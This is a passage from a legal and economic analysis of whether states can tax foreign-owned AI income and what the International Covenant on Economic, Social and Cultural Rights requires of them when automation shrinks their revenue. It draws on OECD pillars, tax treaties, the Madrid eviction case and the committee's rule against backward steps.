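Hebous and colleagues recommend that countries rely more on VAT and similar consumption taxes. Tax treaties do not prevent this, and the collection methods already work. A business that buys a service from abroad reports the VAT itself. When a consumer buys one, the foreign seller registers and pays the VAT, a method that more than 60 countries use. They estimate that a fully effective VAT on digital services could supply up to 12 per cent of tax revenue in advanced economies and 7.7 per cent in low-income countries. These upper limits include domestic services, many of which are already taxed, so the additional revenue would be much smaller.

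VAT would raise little extra revenue for the state in the call-centre example. The firm reclaims the £800,000, and its customers pay the same VAT on their bills whether a person or a machine answers the phone. Banks and schools often cannot reclaim all of their VAT, so the state would keep some of the tax on AI services they bought. But the banks and schools would pay more, and the AI company's profit could stay the same.

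Hebous and colleagues accept that VAT does not tax the foreign supplier's income, but they reply that a digital services tax may not do so either if the supplier raises its prices. The strength of that reply depends on who ends up paying each tax, which they say needs more research, especially for withholding taxes.

A country could also charge customs duties on digital imports. Members of the World Trade Organization had agreed since 1998 not to do so, but they let the agreement lapse in March 2026. Many trade agreements still forbid such duties, and estimates of what they could raise range from 0.01 to 0.33 per cent of government revenue.

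Researchers disagree about whether to tax AI directly. In *Can Siri and Alexa Pay Taxes?*, Hebous and Klemm (2026) argue against it because people ultimately bear the burden of a tax on AI, and singling out one technology risks inefficiency. They would rather tax unusually high profits across the digital economy and fix the rules for cross-border income. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) favor AI taxes, which they think could discourage harmful uses, help displaced workers and pay for oversight of the industry. But they concede that it is hard to say which companies and activities count as AI, and that companies might move to avoid the tax.

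According to Transformer's *Why we need to think about taxing AI*, the tax scholar Reuven Avi-Yonah suggests that raising corporate taxes may be easier for a government that only wants to recover lost revenue. This would only partly help a host state, because a higher corporate tax would still not reach the profit the foreign company makes from the fee.

### Leaving the treaties or buying the shares

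A state can try to change treaties that prevent it from taxing foreign owners, but each change needs the other country's consent, and a home state has little reason to give up revenue. In February 2026 the tax specialist Radhakishan Rawal noted, in an article listed under South Centre's *Cross-Border Services*, that the taxation of services at source was still unresolved fifteen years after governments had recognised it as a major issue. The UN tax convention now under negotiation could change the rules for many countries at once, and *Options for a Protocol on Services under the UNFCITC* (Amaro and Picciotto, 2026) examines possible designs.

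A state can also cancel a treaty on its own. It would then be free to tax AI fees at source, but its companies would lose the treaty's protection when they do business in the other country. Its customers might also face higher prices if the AI companies' home state refused to credit them for the new tax. Kenya's experience suggests that having no treaty does not by itself bring in much revenue.

A public fund that buys shares in AI companies would avoid most of these problems, because a shareholder needs no taxing rights. Several American proposals would give the public a stake without the government having to pay for it. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, which Faivre and Cen describe, would impose a one-time tax on large AI companies, payable in shares. A host state cannot impose such a tax on a foreign company, so it would have to buy shares at the market price.

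Buying enough shares to replace the lost tax would take a great deal of money. If the shares returned 4 per cent a year, the state would need £80 million worth to replace the £3.2 million in wage taxes from one call centre. Closing the worst gap in the EU model, 2.9 per cent of value added, would require shares worth about 73 per cent of a year's value added. Norway has built a fund on that scale, but with oil revenue. The price of AI shares also already includes the profits that investors expect, so the fund would do unusually well only if AI turned out more profitable than they expect. The fund is therefore better seen as insurance against that outcome than as a replacement for a tax.

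### The two OECD pillars

In October 2021, 137 countries and jurisdictions endorsed a tax plan negotiated through the OECD. Its first pillar would have let the countries where customers live tax a share of the largest multinationals' profits, even if those companies had no permanent establishment there. In return, governments would have given up their digital services taxes.

Pillar One has stalled. It needs enough countries to ratify a multilateral treaty, a prospect that Hebous and colleagues called highly uncertain in July 2026. Even if it took effect, it would do little about AI, because it would cover fewer than 100 corporate groups, all with more than €20 billion in revenue and a profit margin above 10 per cent. OpenAI met neither condition in 2025, when it had $13 billion in revenue and made a loss.

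Pillar Two is a minimum tax of 15 per cent on the profits of large multinationals in each country where they operate, and many countries have put it into law. If a group pays less than 15 per cent in one country, another country can collect the difference. This makes tax havens less attractive, but it does not move profit to the countries where the customers are.

Four independent experts appointed by the UN Human Rights Council criticised both pillars in a letter of 30 March 2022 (United Nations, 2022). They sent the letter to the Group of 77, a coalition of developing countries, and similar letters to the OECD, the G20 presidency and the EU. They wrote that Pillar One would move about $125 billion of profits but produce only around $10 billion in tax, with little of it for poorer countries. They feared that the 15 per cent minimum would become a ceiling, because companies in many African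 countries actually pay 20 to 30 per cent. They warned that if the plan reduced developing countries' revenue, it "may constitute a retrogressive step" under the Covenant, meaning a step backwards in people's enjoyment of their rights. They also asked whether anyone had assessed the plan's effect on human rights funding in developing countries.

The letter does not bind any state, and its warning was conditional. Pillar One has never taken effect, so the revenue loss the experts feared from it has not occurred. Their concern about Pillar Two is harder to test. Its minimum tax rate does not require any country to lower its own rate, so the damage would have to come from governments competing for investment.

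The United States has since obtained an exemption from part of Pillar Two. Under the "side-by-side" arrangement participating countries agreed in January 2026, groups with an American parent are now exempt from the two rules that let one country collect top-up tax on profits in another. A host state may still apply its own minimum tax to the profits such a group reports there. In the subsidiary example, that profit is £20,000, which Britain already taxes at 25 per cent.

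## What must a state do with its resources, and do untaxed AI profits count among them?

A state that loses wage taxes must still work towards full enjoyment of the Covenant rights, at a pace that depends on its "available resources". If these resources are only the money in the treasury, a state whose AI income goes abroad owes its people less. If they include taxes the government could have collected, the state must also explain why it did not collect them. UN experts increasingly take the second view, although the Covenant does not mention tax.

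In the EU model, taxing foreign owners at source instead of leaving their income for the home state to tax raises €3 more for every €100 of original value added. Whether a state that never collects that €3 has to account for it depends on what "available" means.

### What a state owes at once

Article 2(1) lets states realise the rights progressively because few could provide all of them in a short time. In *General comment No. 3* (1990), the Committee called this "a necessary flexibility device", but said that states must move towards the goal "as expeditiously and effectively as possible". *The Limburg Principles* (1987), a UN-published expert interpretation of the Covenant, says that the duty exists even when a state's resources are not growing.

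Some duties apply however little money a state has. A state must begin taking "deliberate, concrete and targeted" steps within a reasonably short time of joining the Covenant. The Committee noted that the French text uses a stronger phrase, "to act". A state must also guarantee the rights without discrimination from the start, so a government short of revenue could not save money by refusing retraining to women. It must keep track of whose rights are not being met and, even in a severe recession, protect vulnerable people through fairly cheap, targeted programmes.

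For the dismissed call-centre staff, this means Britain needs a plan for training and employment and has to start carrying it out. The number of training places it must pay for depends on its resources.

The minimum core lies between these two kinds of duty. The Committee said in 1990 that every state must secure at least a basic level of each right. A state where "any significant number of individuals" lacks essential food, primary health care, basic shelter or the most basic education is presumed to be failing its obligations. This rule is not in the Covenant itself; the Committee derived it from more than a decade of examining states' reports. It argued that without the rule the Covenant would lose most of its purpose.

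Some experts think a state owes the minimum core regardless of its resources, and the Limburg Principles come close to this view on subsistence. The Committee is less strict and lets a state plead a lack of resources, but the state must demonstrate that it has made "every effort" to use everything at its disposal and to put the core first.

In Britain, the lost wage taxes would mostly have paid for services well above this level. A poorer country may need such taxes to provide the core. Mathare, a settlement in Nairobi, has struggled to get a public elementary school. If many children there have no other school they can afford, Kenya would have to show that it had made every effort to pay for one. Its weak collection of tax from foreign digital companies would then be part of the evidence.

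### How the Committee judges a plea of poverty

In 2007, states were drafting a procedure that would let individuals complain to the Committee. According to a UN Human Rights Council record of the negotiations, Canada and the United States argued that it would be hard to rule on rights of this kind without interfering in government decisions about resources. Nigeria said that the link to available resources made such rulings difficult for developing countries.

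In *An Evaluation of the Obligation to Take Steps* (2007), the Committee said that in these cases it would consider what the state had done and how quickly, whether the state had used its discretion arbitrarily, whether it had chosen the policy that restricted the rights least, and whether it had considered disadvantaged people. The Committee also promised to respect each state's "margin of appreciation", meaning its freedom to set its own priorities.

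For states that blame "resource constraints" for a step backwards, the Committee listed six further criteria:

- the country's level of development
- how serious the harm is, and especially whether it affects the minimum core
- the economic situation, such as a recession
- other serious claims on the budget, such as a natural disaster or a war
- whether the state looked for low-cost options
- whether it sought help from abroad, or refused help without good reason

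A government that has lost revenue to foreign AI owners would get little help from this list. In the EU model, output grows by 14 per cent, so the government could not cite a recession, and automation is not a disaster or a war. Its difficulty is that revenue from the three main taxes grows by less than 2 per cent. The criteria are only examples, so the Committee could consider this slow revenue growth, but the state would have to raise the point.

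The list also omits the obvious question of whether a state in this position could have raised more tax, and the 2007 statement never mentions tax. The Committee came closest when it required "full use" of available resources from a state that moves backwards or takes no steps at all. In those two situations the state has to justify itself, as it does when it fails to secure the core. The Committee did not say who bears the burden of proof when a state makes progress, but more slowly than it could have by taxing AI profits. A rich host state is most likely to be in this last situation.

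### How "available" came to include money not yet collected

In 1990 and again in 2007, the Committee defined available resources as those "existing within a State" together with international help. The first part covers more than the government's budget, since private income also exists within a state. But it fits some kinds of AI income better than others. In the call-centre example, the £6 million saving stays with the British firm and is clearly within Britain, while the profit inside the £4 million fee belongs to a company in California.

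In *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty and human rights*, Magdalena Sepúlveda Carmona (2014), then the UN's independent expert on extreme poverty, explicitly extended available resources beyond existing money to "potential resources that could be raised through reasonable efforts", including through taxation. She wrote that a state pleading poverty must prove it is "truly unable rather than unwilling" to meet its obligations. This goes further than the 2007 statement because it puts the burden of proof on any state that claims a lack of resources, even one that is making progress.

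Her legal support for this is weaker than her wording suggests. When she applies the idea to the minimum core, she cites, among other documents, the 2007 statement, which does not mention tax. For the general rule, she relies on article 2(1) and a Limburg principle about the "effective use" of resources.

There is a better argument for her conclusion. If only money already in the treasury counted, a government could reduce its obligations by abolishing taxes, and even the richest country could qualify as too poor to run schools. A duty to use the "maximum" of one's resources would then mean very little. But the word "reasonable" matters just as much, because nearly every tax could be higher, and without some limit no state could show that it had done enough.

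A second treaty body, the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child, took up the idea two years later in *General comment No. 19* (2016). The comment interprets a similar phrase in the Convention on the Rights of the Child, which every UN member except the United States has ratified. It defines a budget as including the raising of revenue, and it calls on states to take "all possible measures" to mobilise enough money. On this reading, states must show both effort and results for children.

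The child rights committee also wants states to stop third parties, including businesses, from undermining state revenue. That duty would cover an AI company that used artificial prices between its subsidiaries to move profit out of the country. The duty is harder to apply to a company that sells subscriptions from abroad and owes no local tax under the tax treaty, because the company has not kept the state from collecting anything it was entitled to.

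Later UN documents have treated the point as largely settled. The UN High Commissioner for Human Rights' *Economic, social and cultural rights* (2017) lists expanding revenue among the steps states must take to use their maximum available resources. *Fiscal legitimacy through human rights*, the 2024 report by Attiya Waris, the UN's independent expert on foreign debt, covers collecting money as well as allocating it. The Committee's 2025 tax statement includes the "mobilization of sufficient resources" in sound fiscal policy. In April 2026 the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights adopted a resolution that also covers mobilising resources, according to Tax Justice Network's *Strengthening Public Resource Mobilization through Tax Justice* (2026). The UN human rights office is preparing a report on the subject for the Human Rights Council's 64th session, according to the O'Neill Institute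 (2026).

All of these come from experts, officials or regional bodies, and none binds a state by itself. Repetition makes the interpretation harder to dismiss, but it doesn't show that states have accepted it.

### The case for leaving tax to governments

The text of the Covenant gives some support to governments that consider the level of tax theirs to decide. Article 2(1) requires "all appropriate means" and specifically mentions only legislation. In 1990 the Committee said that each state must decide which means are most appropriate, and that the Covenant is neutral between socialist and capitalist economies. If the Covenant is compatible with both systems, it is hard to see how it could fix the share of income that a state collects in tax. But the Committee reserved for itself the final decision on whether a state had taken all appropriate measures, a power that a sceptical government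 would dispute.

Philip Baker, a British tax barrister, takes a more moderate position in *Taxation and Human Rights* (2025). He accepts that taxes are probably the most important source of money for the rights and that a human rights body may remind states of this. But he says the meaning of article 2(1) for a tax system is still debated. He objects to the Committee judging states by tax principles that many of them may not share, and thinks its 2025 statement shows the influence of campaign groups, including the Tax Justice Network.

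Baker's practical objection is that countries need different taxes. The Committee suggested that states rely more on income taxes and less on VAT, which takes a larger share of poor households' income. Baker replies that VAT is easier to collect and harder to avoid, and that income taxes work badly where much of the economy is informal. Hebous and colleagues reached a similar view of VAT on digital services. A poor country might therefore have good reasons to assign its few tax inspectors to VAT rather than to pursuing AI companies in California.

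Courts have seldom had to decide how much freedom states have. *A link without a right, or ubi nexus, ibi jus* (2024), a study of regional human rights courts, describes a case that cocoa and coffee producers brought against Côte d'Ivoire over taxes they considered excessive. The court of the West African regional bloc ECOWAS said that states have wide discretion in taxation, but that it could still review whether a tax was legitimate and proportionate. The producers lost. A person harmed by an untaxed AI profit would have to make the opposite complaint, that the state taxed too little.

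The two views conflict less than they first appear to. Sepúlveda Carmona also says that human rights law does not prescribe precise tax policies. A state can therefore choose its taxes, but if it claims to lack money, it must account for the taxes it chose not to levy. Potential revenue matters mainly as evidence of whether that claim is true. If Britain pays for its health service with income tax and VAT, it breaches no obligation by leaving AI profits untaxed, but those profits become relevant if it lets the service decline and says it has no money.

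### When the state could tax the profit but does not

Suppose a host state has no tax treaty with the AI company's home state and has never taxed software fees. A 10 per cent withholding tax on the £4 million subscription would raise at least £400,000, which the tax office could collect from the local firm. This money is within the state's reach by any reasonable standard, so a state that claims it lacks resources has to explain why it has not collected it.

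A state that leaves these profits untaxed might have a good explanation. Under Anthropic's terms the local customer would bear the tax, and some firms might stop buying a useful service. The United States might also retaliate with tariffs. A resource is worth only what remains after the cost of obtaining it, so a government that expected to lose more in exports than it gained in tax could fairly say that the revenue was not available. But it would need figures to support this, because a general fear of upsetting Washington would not meet a test of "every effort" if the minimum core were at stake.

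A state can also answer by replacing the tax with a different one, provided the replacement raises the money. That answer is weaker if the new tax falls on the people whose rights the state is trying to protect. A higher consumption tax, for example, would also fall on residents who had lost their jobs.

### When a tax treaty prevents it

Britain cannot tax the American company's profit at source without breaking its treaty with the United States, so the profit is not available for this year's budget. But the Limburg Principles are concerned with factors beyond a state's "reasonable control", and the treaty is only partly beyond Britain's control, because Britain agreed to it and could propose changes or withdraw. The tax treaty also does not release Britain from the Covenant, so Britain has to find a way to comply with both.

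The argument is strongest for treaties that a state has not yet signed. The child rights committee says that states should comply with their obligations towards children "when signing international agreements". A government about to give up its right to tax AI fees should at least estimate what that would cost its schools and clinics. A government is harder to blame for a treaty it signed before anyone could have foreseen AI replacing call-centre staff.

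Whether a duty to renegotiate follows is contested. The argument for one is that states must keep taking steps until the rights are fulfilled. If an old treaty costs a state significant revenue, asking the other side to change it is an obvious and inexpensive step. In its 2025 statement, the Committee similarly said that states should negotiate in good faith on the UN tax convention.

Baker finds that demand odd. He accepts that good faith in negotiations sounds harmless, but he cannot see why joining one treaty should oblige a state to help write another, and he thinks it would be inappropriate for the Committee to criticise a state that stayed out of the negotiations. His objection is weaker against a duty to reopen an existing tax treaty, because the state chose to be bound by that treaty and is using it to explain a shortage of money. Even then, the state could not promise a new agreement,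 because the other government would have to consent.

At most, therefore, a state that relies on a tax treaty as its excuse has a duty to know roughly what the treaty costs it and to ask for better terms if the cost is high. A government facing a loss as large as the one in the EU model would struggle to justify never having raised the matter. A government losing only the £250,000 from one call centre could reasonably direct its diplomatic effort elsewhere.

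A duty to cancel the treaty would be much harder to defend, given the cost to the state's own companies and Kenya's poor results without an American treaty. A government could make every reasonable effort and still conclude that its people were better off with the treaty.

### When the profit is out of reach

The Philippines has the weakest claim to the AI income in the call-centre example. If software in Britain replaces an agent in Manila, the Philippines has no customer, seller or payment to tax, so the profit is not among its available resources on even the broadest reading. The Limburg Principles accept that a state may slow or halt its progress because of a lack of resources or *force majeure*, an event it could not resist. Automation that spreads over many years is a poor example of *force majeure*, but the lost wage taxes could well support a plea of lack of resources.

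The Philippines would still have a duty to tax what it can, secure the minimum core first and find affordable ways to help the dismissed agents. It would also have to seek help abroad. The Committee interprets the Covenant as entitling a state to receive resources that the international community offers, and Sepúlveda Carmona adds that a state short of money must "actively seek assistance", though this does not settle whether anyone has to provide it.

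Kenya is a less clear case because its difficulty is mostly practical. It already taxes foreign companies' digital sales but struggles to collect the money, and uncollected tax cannot fund services such as schools. If Kenya could require financial intermediaries to withhold the tax, as Uruguay and Paraguay do, and could do so at a modest cost, some of the missing money would become available, and the government would have to explain why it had not tried.

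### Why GDP can make a country look richer than it is

Judging whether a state has done enough requires some measure of its means. Researchers who compare countries often use GDP per head. The Social and Economic Rights Fulfillment Index, for example, scores a country's results in areas such as health and education against the best that countries with a similar GDP per head have achieved, so a richer country has to achieve more to get the same score.

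GDP counts what a country produces, even if the profit belongs to foreigners. In the EU model with foreign owners, output rises from €100 to €114, but about €12.80 of that goes abroad, leaving residents with about €101.20. An index based on GDP would compare the country's results with those expected of a country 14 per cent richer, although its residents' income has risen by only about 1 per cent. If its schools and hospitals stayed the same, its score would probably fall.

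The same error affects the tax-to-GDP ratio, which the Committee in 2025 listed among the figures states should analyse when assessing their tax policies. In the EU example under residence taxation, the three main taxes fall from 44.6 to 39.8 per cent of output without any change in tax rates, a fall that could be mistaken for a large tax cut. As a share of residents' income, they rise only from 44.6 to 44.9 per cent.

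Ireland's GDP jumped by about a quarter in 2015, largely because multinational companies moved intellectual property and other assets to their Irish businesses. The country's statistics office responded by publishing modified gross national income, or GNI*. It excludes most of the profit belonging to foreign owners and some items that inflate Irish figures without making residents richer, such as the depreciation of foreign-owned intellectual property. GNI* has since been between half and two-thirds of GDP, so an index that uses GDP holds Ireland to the standard of a country at least one and a half times as rich.

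AI could widen this gap in other countries, but only when the profit arises inside them, for example in a foreign-owned data centre or a subsidiary that owns the software. A subscription bought directly from abroad is an import, which GDP excludes. When the British firm switches to the foreign AI service, the £6 million it saves replaces the £10 million that the call centre contributed to GDP, so GDP reflects the loss.

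Adjusted national income fits article 2(1) better than GDP, because the article refers to the resources available to the state, not to everything companies produce on its territory. But the adjusted figure can understate a state's means. Ireland collects a great deal of corporation tax on profits that GNI* leaves out, and Ireland can spend that money on hospitals.

A fairer measure would start with residents' income and add the tax the state collects, or could reasonably collect, on income that goes abroad. In the EU example, a 19.6 per cent tax at source on the €12.80 would raise about €2.50, bringing the total to €103.70. The rest of the €3 in extra revenue is consumption tax, which people pay out of money already in this total, so adding it would count that money twice. If a treaty prevented the state from taxing at source and the other party refused to change it, the total would stay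 at €101.20.

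## May a state cut social spending when automation shrinks its revenue?

A state that has lost revenue may cut social spending, but the loss alone does not justify the cut. The state must also show that it looked for the money elsewhere. In the EU model, a cut would be hard to justify because the host state collects slightly more tax than before, even when foreigners own all the new machines.

### The rule against backward steps

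Non-retrogression is the presumption that a state may not deliberately reduce people's existing enjoyment of a right without strong justification. It does not appear in the Covenant. The Committee introduced it in 1990, in one sentence of General Comment No. 3. Under that sentence, "deliberately retrogressive measures" would require "the most careful consideration", and the state would have to justify them by reference to all the Covenant rights and to the full use of its maximum available resources.

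The legal scholar Ben Warwick (2019), in *Unwinding retrogression*, counts nine versions of the rule in the Committee's work. The most detailed is in *General Comment No. 19* (2008), on the right to social security. There the Committee sets a "strong presumption" against backward steps and puts the burden of proof on the state. It then asks:

- whether the state had a reasonable justification
- whether it examined the alternatives comprehensively
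- whether the people affected genuinely took part in examining the plan and the alternatives
- whether the measure discriminates, directly or indirectly
- whether it will do lasting harm to the right, unreasonably affect benefits people have already acquired, or leave anyone without the minimum essential level
- whether anyone independent reviewed the measure within the country

The Committee weighs the answers together, so a state can do badly on some questions and still justify its measure. But Warwick notes that a state cannot justify discrimination, and that the Committee treats a backward step that breaches the minimum core as a violation, whatever the other answers are.

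The Committee wrote this list of questions for social security, which it divides into nine branches, including health care. The questions therefore apply to cuts in publicly funded health cover as well as to cuts in unemployment benefit for the dismissed call-centre staff. They apply to schools only by analogy.

### The letter of 2012

Many governments cut spending after the financial crisis of 2008. In a letter dated 16 May 2012, the Committee's chair, Ariranga Pillay, told all parties to the Covenant what such cuts had to satisfy. Pillay accepted that some adjustments are "at times inevitable", but set four requirements:

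- The policy must be temporary and cover only the period of the crisis.
- It must be necessary and proportionate, in the sense that any other policy, or doing nothing, would harm the Covenant rights more.
- It must not discriminate, and must include "all possible measures, including tax measures", to limit the growth of inequality and protect disadvantaged people.
- It must identify the minimum core of the rights, or a basic floor of social protection, and protect it at all times.

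Warwick (2016) argues in *Socio-economic rights during economic crises* that this loosened the rule. Two of the requirements, on discrimination and the minimum core, already applied to every state at all times. Only the other two are specific to backward steps, and they replace a longer list that included consultation and independent review. Those two resemble the emergency clauses of other human rights treaties, which let a state suspend some rights for a time. The Covenant has no such clause, and Warwick thinks it needs none because it already lets states move at the pace their resources allow.

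Warwick also objects that the letter leaves too much open. Pillay did not explain who decides that a crisis has begun or how to tell when it has ended. The word "necessary" is also ambiguous. Read literally, the letter allows a cut only if every other policy would harm the rights more. But Warwick thinks the Committee probably meant a weaker test that balances the rights against the needs of the economy, and fears that governments could use it to trade rights away.

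The Committee never answered this criticism directly, but it revised the tests in its statement *Public debt, austerity measures and the International Covenant* (June 2016). Olivier De Schutter, then a member, explained that the reviews of Ireland and Greece and discussions about Lebanon's debts had prompted the statement. It repeats the letter's definition of "necessary" in full, which supports the literal reading. It drops the reference to the period of the crisis and says that cuts should remain "only insofar as they are necessary". It also restores the six questions from 2008, but only as an example of how the Committee examines cuts to social security.

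This answers much of Warwick's criticism, since a government can no longer cite the letter's shorter test as complete. The statement also carries more authority than the letter, because the whole Committee adopted it, while the chair signed the letter on the Committee's behalf. But the Committee did not say what happens when the two sets of tests give different results, and it still did not define a crisis.

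### How the Committee used the rule after 2008

In practice the Committee seldom applied any version of the rule. Warwick found only nine mentions of it in concluding observations during the five years after the crisis. The Committee also published its findings late, on average five years after an OECD country entered recession. Ten of the first 54 states the Committee examined after the 2012 letter received a reminder of the letter or a passage based on it, according to Warwick's earlier article.

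Ireland was one of them. In 2015 the Committee told it to review all the crisis measures still in place, and repeated that such policies must be temporary, necessary, proportionate and non-discriminatory and must include tax measures. Human Rights Watch (2025) reproduces the passage in its survey of what treaty bodies have written about tax. In that passage, the Committee leaves the review to Ireland and does not assess whether each cut met these criteria.

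The Committee was more critical of the United Kingdom in 2016. It expressed serious concern that austerity since 2010 had fallen disproportionately on disadvantaged people, and asked the government to assess the cumulative effect of its measures. It also criticised the government for raising VAT while cutting corporate tax. But an expression of concern is weaker than a finding that particular cuts broke the Covenant, and the British government has consistently defended austerity.

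The clearest application came in a complaint by Mohamed Ben Djazia, Naouel Bellili and their two children, who lost their rented home in Madrid in October 2013 after their lease expired and the landlord went to court. Ben Djazia had been applying for social housing for twelve years. In 2013, according to GI-ESCR's *Tenants’ right to adequate housing is recognized by the UN Committee*, the regional housing agency sold 2,935 of its 20,600 units and the city's agency sold 1,860 of its 4,700.

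In its *Views adopted by the Committee under the Optional Protocol* (2017), the Committee found that Spain had violated the family's right to housing. It treated the sale of social housing as a retrogressive measure and found that Spain had not explained why it needed to reduce the stock just when the crisis had increased demand. Rodrigo Uprimny, a Committee member, said in UN News' *Spain's eviction violated family's human rights, say UN experts* (2017) that the state had to show that it had taken all the necessary steps and still could not rehouse the family. ESCR-Net, in *Mohamed Ben Djazia and Naouel Bellili v Spain*, concludes more broadly that states must be able to justify both sales of public housing and their use of tax revenue. Warwick (2018), in *Djazia and Bellili v Spain*, called the finding against Spain the Committee's strongest of this kind so far.

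The case is the best available guide to situations where automation shrinks a state's revenue. The Committee required Spain to justify what its authorities did after the financial crisis, even though Spain had not chosen the crisis. A host state likewise does not choose to lose wage taxes when employers replace workers with AI subscriptions bought from a company in California.

### Finding the deliberate act

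The rule applies only once the state takes a measure, and a fall in revenue is not a measure. If a product that a foreign company sells to local firms causes the fall, the host state may have had no part in it.

Even then, it is unclear whether the rule against deliberate backward steps covers any deliberate measure that happens to reduce people's rights or only measures designed to reduce them, a distinction Warwick draws. Most scholars favour the narrower meaning. Warwick points out that British austerity might escape the rule under that meaning, because ministers chose the cuts deliberately but no public evidence shows that they wanted to lower living standards.

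The narrower meaning is hard to reconcile with the Committee's own questions. A government that has compared the alternatives and consulted patients knows what its cut will do, so following the procedure carefully makes its decision more deliberate. The Madrid case is also evidence against the narrower meaning, since the Committee did not need to find that anyone had meant to harm tenants. A better test is whether the state chose the measure knowing that people would lose by it.

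On that reading, a vote to close clinics or lower a benefit is plainly deliberate, whatever caused the shortage of money.

A state's failure to index benefits, or adjust them each year, is harder to classify. If benefits stay the same in cash terms while prices rise by 2 per cent a year, recipients lose about 9 per cent of their buying power in five years, even though parliament has not voted for a cut. If parliament suspended a law that would have raised the benefit, the suspension is a deliberate act, and the Committee lists it among possible violations. If no such law existed, the state has only failed to act, but it may still be in breach because the Committee expects states to check regularly that recipients can afford what they need.

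Refusing to tax AI income is not in itself a backward step, because it does not directly reduce anyone's services. But if the state cuts services, it must show that it made full use of its resources, and the refusal then becomes relevant. Repealing a tax, as Canada did with its digital services tax, is deliberate, but the non-retrogression rule would apply only if services shrank as a result. Signing away the right to tax is closer to a breach in itself, because the Committee's list of violations includes failing to take the Covenant into account when making agreements with other states or with multinational companies.

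Someone challenging a cut would need to show that a service got worse and that the state chose the measure responsible, but would not have to show that AI led to the cut. If the government blames automation, it has to prove how much revenue it lost to automation.

### When a service falls behind the economy

Spending on public services can fall as a share of GDP, and so look like austerity, even when the state provides as much as before. In the EU model with foreign owners and fixed services, the cost of public services falls from 18.3 to 16.3 per cent of value added, although nobody loses a treatment or a school place.

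The Covenant protects what people can actually obtain, so the rule that applies depends on what happens to the service.

| What happens | Example | Rule that applies |
|---|---|---|
| The service shrinks | A hospital performs fewer operations than last year because of a budget cut | Non-retrogression: the state must justify the cut |
| The service stays the same while need grows | The state funds 1,000 training places as before, but twice as many people have lost their jobs | Unsettled: people are worse off, but the state may not have taken a measure |
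| The service grows more slowly than the economy | In the EU model with resident owners, services grow by 7.3 per cent and output by more than 12 per cent | Progressive realisation: the state must use its maximum available resources |

In the last case, residents may want services to grow faster, but they cannot claim that the state has taken a backward step. They can still ask whether it could have done more with its resources. For social security, the Committee requires the state to show that it took the necessary steps within its maximum available resources, but the strong presumption against backward steps does not apply.

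The middle case is likely to be the most common when people lose jobs to AI. Warwick discusses Nolan, Lusiani and Courtis's distinction between a backward step in law and one in people's actual lives. The second category would cover unchanged social housing that can no longer meet a growing need. Proving it takes years of evidence on waiting lists and on what happened to the people waiting. In the Madrid case, the family could point to both twelve years of failed applications and the authorities' sale of housing. The complaint would have been much weaker if the authorities had kept all their housing but built no more.

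A smaller budget does not always mean a smaller service. If AI helps doctors treat the same patients for less money, the state can reduce the health budget without retrogression, meaning a backward step in fulfilling a right. Warwick warns against treating every budget cut as retrogression, though he thinks a drastic and unexplained cut can be judged from the budget itself, before anyone has suffered from it.

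### A test for crises and a loss that lasts

The letter's first requirement, that a cut cover only "the period of crisis", does not fit this kind of loss. Tax revenue recovers after a recession, so a government can promise to reverse its cuts. In the EU model, foreign owners' income leaves the country every year, and nothing in the model brings it back. A cut to meet this loss would therefore either always fail the requirement, because there is no crisis, or be allowed for as long as the government says there is one.

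The letter also starts from economic crises and "a lack of growth". A host state whose economy has grown by 14 per cent faces neither, so it has little claim to special rules, and the ordinary test of 2008 should apply. Under that test, a permanent cut is harder to justify than a temporary one, because the Committee considers, among other things, whether the harm would last.

The 2016 wording suits the problem better because it lets a cut last only while it is necessary, so the justification can expire without a crisis ending. Suppose a government justifies a cut by showing that a tax treaty prevents it from taxing AI income and that it has no better way to pay for the service. If the other country later agrees to change the treaty, the government has to reconsider the cut. The Committee similarly requires states leaving a financial assistance programme to review their policies as the economy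 recovers.

If the gap of 2.9 points opened evenly over 25 years, it would grow by about 0.12 points a year, and a government could meet it with many small cuts, each easy to defend. Reviews held five or more years apart would each cover only a fraction of the total. A cumulative assessment, which the Committee requested from Britain, would therefore be more useful here than testing each measure on its own.

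### Four ways to close a gap of 2.9 points

Suppose a host state faces the worst case in Bastani and colleagues' EU model. For every €100 of value added before automation, it now produces €114 but has a revenue shortfall of about €3.30 a year. The government considers four ways of closing the gap. The amounts come from the model and assume that public services stay at their old level.

| Choice | Size needed | Who bears the cost |
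|---|---|---|
| Cut health care and other public services | About 18 per cent of the whole services budget | Patients, pupils and staff |
| Raise the consumption tax | From 19.6 to 23.6 per cent | Residents, when they spend |
| Borrow | 2.9 per cent of value added every year | Future taxpayers |
| Tax AI income at source | The ordinary 19.6 per cent capital tax, which leaves a gap of 0.2 points | Foreign owners, unless they pass the tax on |

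An 18 per cent cut to health care meets the first condition of the rule, because it is a deliberate measure and patients will get less care unless efficiency improves enough to make up for it. The cut would be larger if the whole €3.30 had to come from health care.

The government now has to give a reasonable justification, and it will cite the gap. But tax revenue has risen by more than the cost of the same services. The gap arises because pensions, benefits and the rest of the budget are allowed to rise with value added. Cash benefits came to 17.6 per cent of value added in 2023. If they rose by 2.8 per cent, in line with wages, instead of by 14 per cent, in line with value added, the state would save about €2 of the €3.30 gap. Recipients could still buy more than before and would not fall behind people in work.

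A government that cut hospital spending by 18 per cent so that benefits could grow by 14 per cent would therefore fail the test on alternatives. It would probably also fail the test on discrimination if the people who lost treatment could not pay for private care. Consulting patients and commissioning an independent review would improve the government's procedure, but the cut would still lack a justification. Under the letter, the cut is not temporary, and it is unnecessary because other policies would plainly do less harm.

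Raising the consumption tax can be a backward step even though it takes no service away. Warwick includes higher taxes on essential goods among the measures that may reduce the enjoyment of rights. If sellers passed on the whole increase, prices would rise by about 3.3 per cent. Wages have risen by only 2.8 per cent, so workers could buy about half a per cent less than before automation. Someone living on a benefit that the state did not raise could buy over 3 per cent less.

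The increase could pass if the government protected those people, for instance by raising the lowest benefits or exempting food. Discrimination may be harder to establish than it looks because, as De Schutter, Lusiani and Chaparro note, the heavier burden of VAT on poor households shrinks or disappears when the tax is measured against spending instead of income. The government would also have to explain why residents should pay when the untaxed income belongs to foreigners.

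A loan does not at first deprive anyone of anything, so the non-retrogression rule does not apply to it. The Committee accepts that debt can help states realise the rights, but it is concerned about loan conditions, because a state that accepts a loan requiring unjustified cuts violates the Covenant. Both the lender and the borrower should assess how such conditions would affect human rights before the loan is made.

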